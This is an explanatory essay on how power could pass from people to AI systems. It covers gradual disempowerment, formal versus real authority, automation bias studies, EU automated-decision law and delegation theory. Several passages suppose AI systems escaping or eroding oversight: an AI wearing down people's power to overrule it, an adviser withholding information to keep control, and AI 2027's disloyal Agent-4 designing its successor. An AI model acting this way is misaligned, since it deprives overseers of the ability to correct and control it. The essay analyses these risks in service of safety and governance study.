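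In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss of control in which the machines work well. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems cannot run without human work, so they have had to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI takes over the work, these systems will no longer depend on people, and deliberate steering will lose much of its force.

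Their account starts with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because somebody wants her work. But AI labour doesn't tire, copying it takes only computing power, and most of the rules and taxes on employing people don't apply to it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. As wages disappear, so does the spending that firms relied on to learn what people wanted.

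Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, through shares or state payments, while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

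Culture has had a similar safeguard. Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to fade as their communities failed. Once AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, a belief could spread even if it harmed every person who held it. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would take on the character after only a few lines of prompting.

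In the state, the safeguard is rulers' dependence on their citizens, which Ball also described. It has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies, and had automated police that could predict and prevent protests, could ignore them more easily still. Elections might continue, but the laws could become too complicated for voters, or even politicians, to follow without AI.

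Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. A state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing wealth on influencing law and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. The final result could come about without anyone wanting it, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

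They propose some measurements that would show whether this is happening:

- the share of GDP that goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much they spend unsupervised
- the proportion of widely read or watched material that people made
- the complexity of legislation, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

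High readings would show that people were doing and deciding less, but a dictator's automated economy could produce the same readings. To show that nobody was in control, an investigator would also have to find that presidents and chief executives wanted a different outcome but couldn't get it, and that replacing any single official or AI made no difference. The premium in the water example would pass this test. The council could replace the water AI every month and the reservoir level would stay the same.

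Evidence about individual users bears on one step of the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats people as disempowered when relying on AI distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values. Deferring to a chatbot is not enough. The study connects this with the gradual account through competition: if people using AI produce work that conflicts with human values, but do it faster and more cheaply than unaided people, a growing share of important work will conflict with those values. Finding such users would support that mechanism, but it would be far from showing that a society had lost control, since one person's bad habit is much easier to reverse.

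### Objections to the gradual account

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on coups, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that even if human wages disappear, somebody will own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from ever more AI may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. The owners would also be the paying audience for culture. Economic power would be severely concentrated, but a small group of people would still be in charge. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and agree to stop. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with the technical problem of alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power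 concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so Davidson's argument depends more heavily on the state. He added that people can receive income in name only. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, collects a great deal of money, but the King has very little say over it. Culture itself shapes what the paying audience wants, and the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than controls it. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the institution, its human leaders may end up as rubber stamps, but if the systems are loyal to the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship.

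Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs knew that Louis XVI had been executed too. The objection seems right. Although the British crown is good evidence that a title can outlast the power that went with it, it is weak evidence that rulers can lose power without a fight.

Davidson also asks why leaders who saw this coming would not change the AI's goals. One possible answer he gives is that customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings and come to believe their own products, and nobody hears the warning. He finds this coherent but unlikely, because the people who run AI companies have strong reasons to want the truth and could keep truthful models for themselves.

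Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these scenarios on sociological grounds because their feedback only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies and changed their course. Expectations can change it too, as when a rumour of insolvency brings down a sound bank, so the prospect of AI dominance might cause an upheaval before AI dominates anything. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect automated policing to weaken it and competition to punish countries that hold back. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth slide seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep control. A country swinging between panic, prohibition and hasty adoption would not reach many of its goals either.

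### One dominant AI or billions

Parekh objects to the idea of one or two AIs running things, and expects billions of them to work with and for eight billion people. The number matters because rival AIs can together produce a result that none of them chose. If a single AI dominates, it has no such rivals, and control most likely belongs to that AI or to whoever it obeys.

The result might look the same from the outside, though. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a single AI that has to respect people's welfare and that people can overrule. Wearing down their power to overrule it barely reduces welfare as the AI measures it, so doing this can be the rational strategy even if the AI has no competitors and no malign final goal. People would then have formal authority that they couldn't enforce. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could also lead to this outcome. Someone who saw ministers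 signing whatever the software put in front of them could not tell from that alone which process had caused it.

Billions of AI systems might offer some protection because, as Bales notes, people could ally with some against others where none has a decisive lead. But this depends on how many independent aims the systems have, rather than on how many systems there are. If one company can rewrite the instructions of a billion assistants overnight, they amount to a single instrument under that company's control. Parekh rightly devotes the second part of his series to who owns the agents. Separately owned systems could also join forces to seize control and share the proceeds. Bales suggests they could also do damage without any plan, as a swarm of locusts does even though each one eats very little.

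Even if everyone had a loyal assistant, some people could still lose power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the same small grid world. When the assistant could intervene directly and pursued the goal it inferred its user had, the bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the generated worlds. When it tried instead to maximise its user's own power to influence events, the figure was 27 per cent. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulations can't show how often this would happen in a city, but they do show that an assistant can serve its user well at other people's expense. If every resident had an assistant bidding for water, the top-floor tenants could still end up with none, even though no councillor, company or AI had decided that they should.

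## When advice amounts to a decision

The caseworkers in the benefits office sign every refusal, but software advises them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the official right to make or overrule a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The caseworkers have all the formal authority, but the software may have most of the real authority. People can also have formal authority over other people without much real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, and top executives often approve whatever the divisions put forward. A president really controls only a few of the decisions that the executive branch takes.

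An adviser with no right to decide can still determine the outcome by supplying the facts, choosing which options to present, recommending one of them, or acting unless someone stops it. Some writers on AI use the term *decision handoff* for cases where AI systems settle decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to people. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, proposed a scale with ten levels:

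| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
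| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A single number can't describe the benefits office very well. The software there might collect every tax record and bank statement without help, estimate the chance of fraud, leave the decision to the caseworker, and send out the money automatically. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The benefits office would have automated every function except selecting a decision.

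Both schemes record who performs a step, not whose choice prevails. A level 4 system only makes suggestions, but if a tired caseworker accepts them all, it can have more real authority than a level 6 system, which acts unless someone objects. This would happen if an alert caseworker with good information and plenty of time stopped every bad action by the level 6 system.

### Supplying the facts

Suppose the city council's rule is to ban hosepipes whenever the forecast for the end of September puts the reservoirs below 35 per cent. The water AI supplies the forecast and never recommends anything. It has run three defensible forecasts with different assumptions about rain, which give 31, 38 and 44 per cent. The council will ban hosepipes if the AI reports only the first, but not if it reports only one of the others. The councillors apply their own rule and values, and nobody has lied to them,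 but the AI's choice of forecast determines whether there is a ban.

On the 1978 scale this would count as little or no automation, because the computer proposes no action. The automation is easier to see in the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, where the AI has taken over acquiring and analysing information while people make all the decisions.

Control of this kind works only on close decisions. In a wet year, when all three forecasts are above 50 per cent, the AI's choice among them makes no difference, and it would have to report something false to bring about a ban. A false report is riskier because a councillor can drive to the reservoir and read the gauge. She can't check a June forecast for September that way, so she would need a second forecaster who didn't rely on the first one's data. If the council's only other source is a consultant who gets the figures from the water AI,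 it has no independent check on the forecast.

It would help the councillors to ask the AI for all three forecasts and what each one assumes about the rain. They would then have to decide how much risk of a dry autumn to accept, a choice they didn't get to make when they had only a single figure.

### Choosing the options

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that studies like Dahl's looked only at openly contested decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up at all, so that others decide only safe issues. An observer who counts votes will miss this because the excluded issue never reaches a vote.

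Software that only advises an official can still determine the outcome by limiting the options it shows. If a caseworker's screen offers only "pay" and "refuse", she will refuse a claim with a missing document. She might have written to the claimant instead if the screen had included that option. Whoever designed the screen decided that the claimant wouldn't get a letter, even though the caseworker chose freely between the two options she had.

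The order of the options can matter as much as their number. Three councillors have to save water, and they rank the possibilities differently:

- Aziz: a hosepipe ban, then higher prices, then buying water from the next county (A-B-C)
- Brook: higher prices, then buying water, then a ban (B-C-A)
- Costa: buying water, then a ban, then higher prices (C-A-B)

Two of the three prefer a ban to higher prices, two prefer higher prices to buying water, and two prefer buying water to a ban. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so every option loses to one of the others. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the software that drafts the agenda can produce any result:

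| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices or buying | Prices | Prices or ban | Ban |
| Ban or buying | Buying | Buying or prices | Prices |
| Ban or prices | Ban | Ban or buying | Buying |

This assumes that the councillors vote for whichever option they like better at each step, but they might look ahead instead. With the first agenda, Brook can see that a win for higher prices will lead to a ban, which she likes least, so she votes for buying water, which wins both rounds. But even if all three councillors look ahead, the three agendas still produce three different results, so an agenda-setter who knows them well can still get the result they want by choosing a different order.

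The order of votes can decide the outcome only when majority preferences form a circle, so that every option would lose to some other. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, that option wins in any order when people vote sincerely, and the only way to defeat it is to leave it off the list. Order shouldn't matter either for a caseworker who decides alone and has clear preferences, though an omission still does. The councillors could also vote down the agenda and write their own, if they notice that the agenda matters. All three may well think the vote was fair, since a majority approved each step.

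### Recommending, and why the official signs

Aghion and Tirole built a simple model of how a recommendation can amount to a decision. An official has the right to choose among several options, which look alike until someone studies them. Some are bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. With probability E, the official learns what every option is worth to her, and otherwise she learns nothing. Her adviser learns about the options with probability e, and then suggests the one the adviser likes best.

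If the official is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the adviser suggests. If she isn't but the adviser is, she accepts the suggestion, because in the model it is better for her on average than doing nothing. If neither of them is informed, nothing happens. Treating the two chances as independent gives:

P(the official's choice prevails) = E

P(the adviser's choice prevails) = (1 − E)e

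P(nothing happens) = (1 − E)(1 − e)

If a caseworker has five minutes for each file, so that E is 0.1, and her software has an e of 0.9, the software settles 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81 per cent of cases. She settles 10 per cent, and the remaining 9 per cent stay unsettled. She keeps the right to overrule the software in every case. If her manager gives her an hour for each file and E rises to 0.6, she settles 60 per cent and the software settles 36 per cent, although the software and the rules have not changed.

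She isn't being lazy when she signs. Let B be the value to her of getting her favourite option, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the adviser's favourite. Before counting the cost of her own study, her expected benefit is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If B is 100 and α is 0.8, this comes to 10 + 64.8 = 74.8, compared with 10 without the software. Even if α were only 0.3, meaning the software served her rather badly, she would get 34.3 and would still do better to sign than to leave the files in the tray. Real authority can therefore rest with an adviser whose aims are far from the official's, as long as the official has no better information.

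The model also explains why she doesn't study the files more carefully. She gains (1 − αe)B by becoming informed, so better advice makes her own study less worthwhile. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.6B to 0.28B. An office that buys better software should expect its staff to know less about each case, even if nobody tells them to trust it and their contracts stay the same. Over the years they may also lose the skill to judge the advice. Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that move real authority downwards while formal authority stays at the top. These include overload and urgent deadlines, both of which a benefits office faces in a recession, and having several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene.

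The adviser may also have a reason to keep the official ignorant. If it shares information that would make her own study easier, her choice will prevail more often and its own less often. Let β be the fraction of its best result that the adviser gets when the official's favourite wins. Under the official's authority, the adviser gains by sharing the information only if β is greater than e, the probability that the adviser is informed. An adviser that is informed 90 per cent of the time and gets half of its best result from the official's favourite does better to say nothing. Even if the software has no interests, the company that sells it does, and explaining how the software works may not serve them.

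The official can have more power than the formula suggests. As Aghion and Tirole point out, the formula assumes that she would rather accept any relevant option than do nothing. If one option would harm her, she can refuse to sign until the adviser produces evidence that the recommended option isn't the harmful one. This works when she can check the evidence with little effort. A caseworker with five minutes can't assess the whole file, but she can insist on seeing the medical certificate before she refuses a claim from someone who says he is dying.

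Another difficulty is that the official in the model knows α. In a real office, someone would have to find out how closely the software's recommendations match what the staff would want if they had read the files. This is hard to do because the staff mostly have not read them.

### Acting unless stopped

At levels 6 and 7 of the 1978 scale, the software's decision takes effect unless the person objects. How much of a safeguard this is depends on how many decisions the person has time to review. If the software stops 1,000 payments a day and the staff have until midnight to veto, but can examine only 40, the other 960 stops take effect unreviewed, however good the staff are.

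Suppose caseworkers could examine every stopped payment. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action afterwards, at some loss. If restoring a payment takes a caseworker half a day of paperwork, she might put that burden at 40. She puts the damage from some wrongful stops at 20 and from others at 100. She reverses the more damaging stops and lets the others stand, knowing that they are wrong.

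When software only recommends, it has no real authority if the official is always informed (E = 1). When it acts first, it keeps some authority even then, over every mistake that is more trouble to undo than to tolerate. The office could reduce that authority by making reversal easier, for instance with a button that restores the payment at once. It could also change the default so that payments continue unless a caseworker stops them. Claimants in the 960 cases that nobody examines would then be paid, with the same software, staff and information.

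### What a low override rate can show

Offices that use AI advice often point out that a person makes the final decision, and critics often reply that the person hardly ever disagrees. Neither remark settles who has real authority. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the official and the adviser favour the same option. She overrules a recommendation only if she is informed and the two of them differ, which happens with probability E(1 − α). Two very different offices can therefore have the same override rate:

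| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the caseworker is informed (E) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance that she and the software favour the same option (α) | 0.8 | 0.975 |
| Recommendations overruled, per 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Recommendations signed without knowing the case, per 1,000 | 900 | 200 |

Caseworkers in the northern office defer to the software, while those in the southern office mostly read the files and find that the software is right.

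An inspector could tell the two offices apart by planting errors. If she slips in 100 recommendations that any informed caseworker would reject, the northern staff will catch about 10 and the southern staff about 80. The share each office catches is its E. She would have to use closed files or intercept the results before they reached a claimant. She would also have to keep the timing secret, or the staff would read more carefully than usual during the test.

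The earlier test, which hides the advice on a random half of cases, shows only whether the advice changes decisions, and a change may be an improvement. Planted errors show whether staff would stop a bad recommendation. To learn whether staff should follow the advice, the inspector also needs to know how the cases turned out. Advice can be good even when staff defer to it. The northern office signs 90 per cent of its recommendations without checking them, and most of them meet its own standards.

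### What happens in experiments

Researchers have run both kinds of test on professionals. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decided whether arrested people could go free before trial without paying cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring rule, uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate how likely they are to miss court or commit another crime. In nearly 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. Seeing it had little overall effect on the decisions.

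On that evidence, the scoring rule had almost no real authority over bail, no matter how often the judge agreed with it. But the average may hide opposite effects that cancel out. Imai and colleagues found suggestive signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it scored as risky. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used data from the same trial to test whether the judge should have followed the recommendations more often. They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the scores alone would have been less accurate than the judge's.

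In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent. If the radiologists had ignored the suggestions, each group's two figures should have been close together, unless the images with wrong suggestions were also much harder.

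Experience helped, but even the experts got most of those images wrong. Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. They didn't have to follow the advice, and their lower average includes the three cases where nothing was wrong with it.

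The judge and the radiologists are hard to compare. A judge at a bail hearing has the defendant and the lawyers in the room and may think a score adds little, whereas a suggested classification answers the exact question the radiologist is trying to answer. In the model, this would be a difference in E. The experiments with planted errors are also limited because they contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. People who keep seeing mistakes may become suspicious, so staff might catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic where the software is nearly always right.

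These studies show that the right to overrule a machine can matter a great deal in one setting and rather little in another. None of them supports a general estimate of how often people defer to machines.

### When the law treats advice as a decision

European law has had to settle when advice counts as a decision, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies only to decisions. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

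A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, the agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say what went into the score and with what weight. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

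The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have a right to an explanation, but SCHUFA, the scoring agency, would not have to explain the score because it would have decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

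The court came close to holding that real authority can be enough to make an organisation a decision-maker. SCHUFA had no right to grant or refuse loans, but it acquired a decision-maker's duties because of how lenders used its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion depends on a finding of fact about those lenders. The same score might not be a decision if a lender treated it as one consideration among many.

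But "almost all cases" is a rate of agreement, so it can't show whether a bank defers to SCHUFA or examines its applicants and reaches the same view. The difference matters a good deal to who controls lending, though it may not matter much to the applicant's right to an explanation, since the score hurts her either way. To find out which the bank does, a court would have to ask how it decides when the score is missing or plainly wrong.

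A later case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its February 2025 judgment, the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets him understand and challenge the decision.

If a person reviews the machine's output before it takes effect, a company can argue that the decision isn't *solely* automated. Four Uber drivers tested that argument after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found in three of the four cases that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that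 its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the result. The caseworker in Aghion and Tirole's model needs both before her choice can prevail, and a reviewer who lacks either will let the machine's output stand.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. At present, a company's claim that it needed automation for a contract can be weakened if a person could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, that fact would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to the Uber case and concluded that the company would have been in a stronger position. The study also warned that employers could more easily refuse workers' requests for their own data. Other Uber drivers had used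 such requests to get evidence about the systems that managed them, and without that kind of evidence it is hard to prove that a human reviewer was a formality.

The member states have been less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the change to the structure of Article 22 from its draft. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, lists some twenty simplifications and clarifications on personal data and cookies, none of which concerns automated decisions. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but talks between the institutions can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament was still discussing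 the package in mid-November 2026. Until the institutions agree on a change, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply as they stand.

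## How authority is delegated and what the delegator keeps

SCHUFA came to decide on loans because banks relied on its scores, though nobody had granted it that authority. A legislature, council or company can also give an AI system authority openly. If the giver keeps a right to limit, supervise or withdraw that authority, the grant is a *delegation*, and its terms largely determine who is in control afterwards.

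### The terms of a grant

Suppose the city councillors are tired of arguing about hosepipes every July. They pass a resolution that gives the water AI authority to restrict water use in a drought. The resolution has six terms, and someone later proposes an amendment to each:

| Term | Original resolution | Amendment | Effect of the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate (what the AI is to achieve) | End the summer with the reservoirs at least 40 per cent full | Manage the water in the public interest | The AI chooses between gardens and the river |
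| Discretion (what it may settle itself) | Which districts to restrict and when, but never household taps | Any restriction at all | The AI can decide who goes without water |
| Reporting | Every order, with reasons, and a list of the districts it left alone | Orders only | Councillors may not notice a district that the AI always spares |
| Veto | Orders wait 48 hours, and a committee can stop them | Orders start at once, and the committee can cancel them at its monthly meeting | About two in three ten-day bans end before the committee meets |
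| Further delegation | None | The AI may pass decisions to other software | Whoever supplies that software may be running the drought |
| Withdrawal | Five of the nine councillors can end the grant | Six must agree | Four councillors can keep the AI in place against the other five |

The AI is equally capable in every row. Some of the amendments don't give control to the AI; the last one, for example, gives it to a minority of the council.

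The effect of each term also depends on the others. Councillors can't veto an order they don't hear about in time, and a vague mandate does less damage if five of them can end the grant next week.

If the resolution doesn't mention further delegation, a court would have to supply a rule. Traditionally, the law of agency doesn't let an agent chosen for personal judgement pass the job to someone else. That rule is hard to apply to software, because the supplier may replace the model overnight and keep the name. Councillors who want to choose their delegate would have to write into the grant that each new version needs their approval.

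### Lending authority and giving it away

In *The Six Books of the Commonwealth*, the French jurist Jean Bodin (1576) distinguished rulers who own their power from those who have it on loan. He defined sovereignty as absolute and perpetual. People who hold even great power for a limited term are only its trustees and custodians. The people or prince who can take it back remain sovereign, just as someone who lends out property still owns it. The Roman dictator was therefore not sovereign, because he held his enormous emergency powers under a temporary commission. But a people who gave someone power for life, with no conditions and no right of recall, would have given sovereignty away.

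By this test, the amount of discretion doesn't matter. An AI that decided everything in a country for one year, under a grant that lapsed unless parliament renewed it, would be a trustee. Alexander's prompt for an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit has no end date or right of recall, so it looks like a gift. Bodin thought that a magistrate who kept power by force after his term became sovereign in fact, just as a robber possesses what he has stolen.

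In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called the person who acts on another's authority the *actor* and the person who gives that authority the *author*. A lawyer who settles a claim within her instructions, for example, binds her client as firmly as if he had signed the papers himself. In Hobbes's account of how a state begins, everyone authorises in advance whatever the sovereign will do. Subjects can't then accuse the sovereign of wronging them, because its acts count as their own. They also can't cancel the arrangement for a breach, because they made their agreement with one another and the sovereign promised nothing. People who authorised an AI on these terms would remain responsible for everything it did and would have no right to stop it.

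Hobbes also distinguished a sovereign from a minister by who may choose the successor. A king elected for life is sovereign if he can name his own heir, but he is the electors' minister if they will choose the next king. For an AI that designs its replacement, permission to delegate further would be the most important term of the delegation, though it can look minor.

John Locke (1689), in *Two Treatises of Government*, denied that anyone could make Hobbes's unlimited grant, because nobody can transfer more power than they have and nobody has arbitrary power over their own life. He also argued that a legislature may not transfer its law-making power, because the people gave it power only "to make laws, and not to make legislators". *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025) traces this argument to the idea of subdelegation, on which Congress holds its powers by delegation from the people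 and can't pass them on without the people's consent. On Locke's view, a parliament that voted unanimously to let an AI write the laws would be giving away power that still belonged to the people. Only the people could decide who should make the law, and whether an AI could rightly hold that power is a separate question.

### Nondelegation and automated decisions

American constitutional law has a rule much like Locke's. Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may not transfer its legislative power, but it may let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. I-CONnect's *Nondelegation Nonrevolution* describes the doctrine as strict on paper and permissive in practice. The Supreme Court has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest" or setting "fair and equitable" prices (Keane 2026), so in effect the doctrine hardly limits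 an agency's discretion.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, asked whether Congress could let an agency make rules by algorithm. They imagined the federal workplace safety agency simulating how employers would respond to various possible rules. People would draft the rules and set the goal, and the algorithm would pick the rule that served the goal best. Coglianese and Lehr saw no constitutional obstacle. Such an algorithm needs an *objective function*, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise, and they reasoned that if courts find "the public interest" intelligible enough, a measurable goal must be too.

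In 1936 the US Supreme Court called a grant of law-making power to private parties "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Coglianese and Lehr therefore had to explain why a machine would be a more acceptable delegate than a private company. They argued that companies have interests of their own, whereas an algorithm maximises what officials tell it to. Officials can also reject its choice, change its specifications or "pull the plug".

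Their last argument was that an algorithm is a measuring instrument. A federal appeals court had let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company, Arbitron, to measure radio audiences, because the commission still judged what served the public interest. They argued that an agency delegates no more to an algorithm than food inspectors delegate to a thermometer when working out how cold to keep fish.

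The comparison to a thermometer is weak because the algorithm chooses the rule instead of just measuring something. It would have no discretion only if officials had specified everything that mattered, including exactly how to weigh injuries against costs. A modern language model usually doesn't have an objective function for the particular job either. Its developers train it on other goals, and an official then instructs it in ordinary words. If the instruction is to set fair prices, the model has about as much discretion as a human official would. That delegation might pass the Supreme Court's lenient test, but mathematical precision wouldn't be the reason.

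Coglianese and Lehr conceded that officials may be unable to watch a fast system in real time, and could then only disable or change it afterwards. Much of their case depends on officials having the right to sign or override decisions. But the benefits caseworkers also have that right, and the software may still have most of the real authority.

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than the current system provides. An official may well put personal ambitions ahead of a statute. But a faithful algorithm must also pursue the mandate it was given, and someone other than the agency may have shaped what it pursues.

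If a company built the model and can change it, the agency could be delegating to that company, with all its interests, even if everyone calls it delegating to a machine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the government may not give a private actor unsupervised governmental authority. The required supervision can be light. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company forecasts the costs that determine what carriers pay. The company's figures take effect unless the FCC intervenes within 14 days, which is roughly level 6 on the 1978 scale of automation.

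Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object that the doctrine, like the rules on giving reasons and on judicial review, assumes that humans make the decisions. They would treat some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and businesses, without attributing personhood to them. This would make an AI's power visible even where an official signs everything, but it wouldn't by itself settle which powers an agency may grant.

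Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law for terms to attach to new grants of authority. Legislatures and courts already have to control agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. They do this partly by limiting each agency's mandate and partly by requiring it to give reasons. A judge who can't tell whether a safety standard is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it made up later.

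Caputo would let an AI do the technical work of setting the threshold at which an AI company must fully evaluate a new system for danger. An accountable person might then accept or reject the result. People might have to make some decisions themselves or give the AI close instructions, such as on how the military may use autonomous AI. The approach relies on the AI's stated reasons being its real ones, which is hard to establish for both AI and human officials.

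Congress has trouble taking back power it has delegated to the president. It can grant a power by simple majorities, with the president's signature. But the president can veto a later bill to take the power back, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Diedrich (2026) examines this "retrieval problem" and the resulting ratchet, in which power moves to the president more easily than it moves back.

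### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Legal doctrine mostly concerns who may decide, and deals less with delegates that could disobey. In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, drew a distinction that covers both problems. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adopts it. In a *trust handoff*, people put AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to, and rely on them not to. In a *decision handoff*, people let AI systems decide, formally or in practice.

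Kokotajlo's small examples come from his own programming. He made a trust handoff when he let Claude Code write most of a codebase, knowing that it could have inserted security holes he wouldn't notice. He made a decision handoff later, when he also stopped choosing how to organise the files. He now gives a general goal and accepts whatever the software suggests, unless he can see within two seconds that it is insane.

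His large-scale examples come from *AI 2027*. In one branch, an AI company runs thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4, which programs better than any human. The copies help run their own network security, and the company asks them to design their successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, it and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world. In another branch, an AI called Safer-4 obeys a human oversight committee, but it negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart without help, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever members had objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree.

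A city council could hand over either decisions or trust to an AI without the other. If only the AI understands the software it wrote to open the dam gates, the council has handed over trust, even if council members make every decision about water. If the AI decides every water restriction but a person has to turn each valve, the council has handed over decisions but much less trust.

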